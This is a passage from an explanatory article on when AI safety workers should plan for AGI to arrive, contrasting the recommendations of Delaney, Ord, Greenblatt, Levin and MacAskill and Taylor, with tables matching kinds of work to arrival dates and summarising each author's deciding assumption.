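The engineer should prepare for early AGI and the student for late AGI, even though they have the same forecast and goals. Many people in AI safety are closer to the student than the engineer. Delaney points out that the field is young and that many of its members are still gaining influence quickly, so they would have much more if AGI came late. One reader of Ord's Forethought essay found this encouraging. The reader wrote that a college student can abandon a career to work on an emergency only once, so the timing needs to be right.

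The best timeline to focus on depends on the kind of work as well as the person doing it. Another reader asked Delaney for a table of specific actions against specific timelines, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Nobody has published one, but Delaney and Forethought give enough examples to build a simpler version.

| Kind of work | Arrival dates it suits best | Source |
|---|---|---|
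| Policy and governance inside AI companies | very early | Delaney |
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already exist | early | Forethought |
| US government policy | nearly all | Delaney |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | medium and late | Delaney |
| Outreach to high-school and college students | medium and late | Forethought |
| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | medium and late | Forethought |
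| Building an AI safety field in China | late | Forethought |

Candidates for junior offices appear low in the table because they need years to reach posts where they could influence AI policy. Work on US government policy is the only option on the list that suits nearly every AGI arrival date, which makes it attractive to someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive. But Delaney adds that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advice on AI safety, policy advocates may do better planning for a later arrival.

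Ord also favours specialisation. In the interview with Wiblin, he extends his example of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it doesn't, but the same people don't have to do both. Likewise, he thinks governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, while individuals concentrate on what they are well placed to do.

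This makes the right choice depend on what others are doing. If a hundred people each read the case for short timelines and act on it without coordinating, they can meet the need for work on short timelines but leave too few people working on longer ones. Greenblatt's advice to most people could therefore be good for the next person who follows it but stop being good once enough others have. Without a count of how many people are preparing for each timeline, neither he nor Ord can show how close the field is to that point.

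### How far apart are they?

The positions partly overlap. Ord accepts that short-timeline work has special advantages, Levin doesn't rule out differences of degree, and MacAskill and Taylor recommend short-timeline work to the people best placed to act now. They disagree most about people who could do either kind of work, such as a researcher choosing between a one-year project on today's models and a new field that would take until 2032 to mature.

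| Author | Recommendation | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Taylor, for Forethought | Experienced people who can start now should prepare for about 2027, funders for about 2035, and people working on a better future for about 2045 | Success is worth 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027, and only some people can reduce risk by enough in 2027 to make up for it |
| Ord, for Forethought | Governments and universities should hedge more against early AGI, and the safety field should keep some slow projects | AGI will probably take more than five years, and the best slow projects are several times better than the alternatives |
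| Greenblatt, in reply to Ord | Most people should focus on short timelines | Early work has more leverage and remains useful if AGI comes late |
| Levin | Weight each period by the importance of its decisions and by leverage, which puts about 44% before 2029 | Work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in the following eight years |
| Delaney | Aim for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, adjusted for role and career stage | The reasons to favour early dates are slightly stronger than the reasons to favour late ones |
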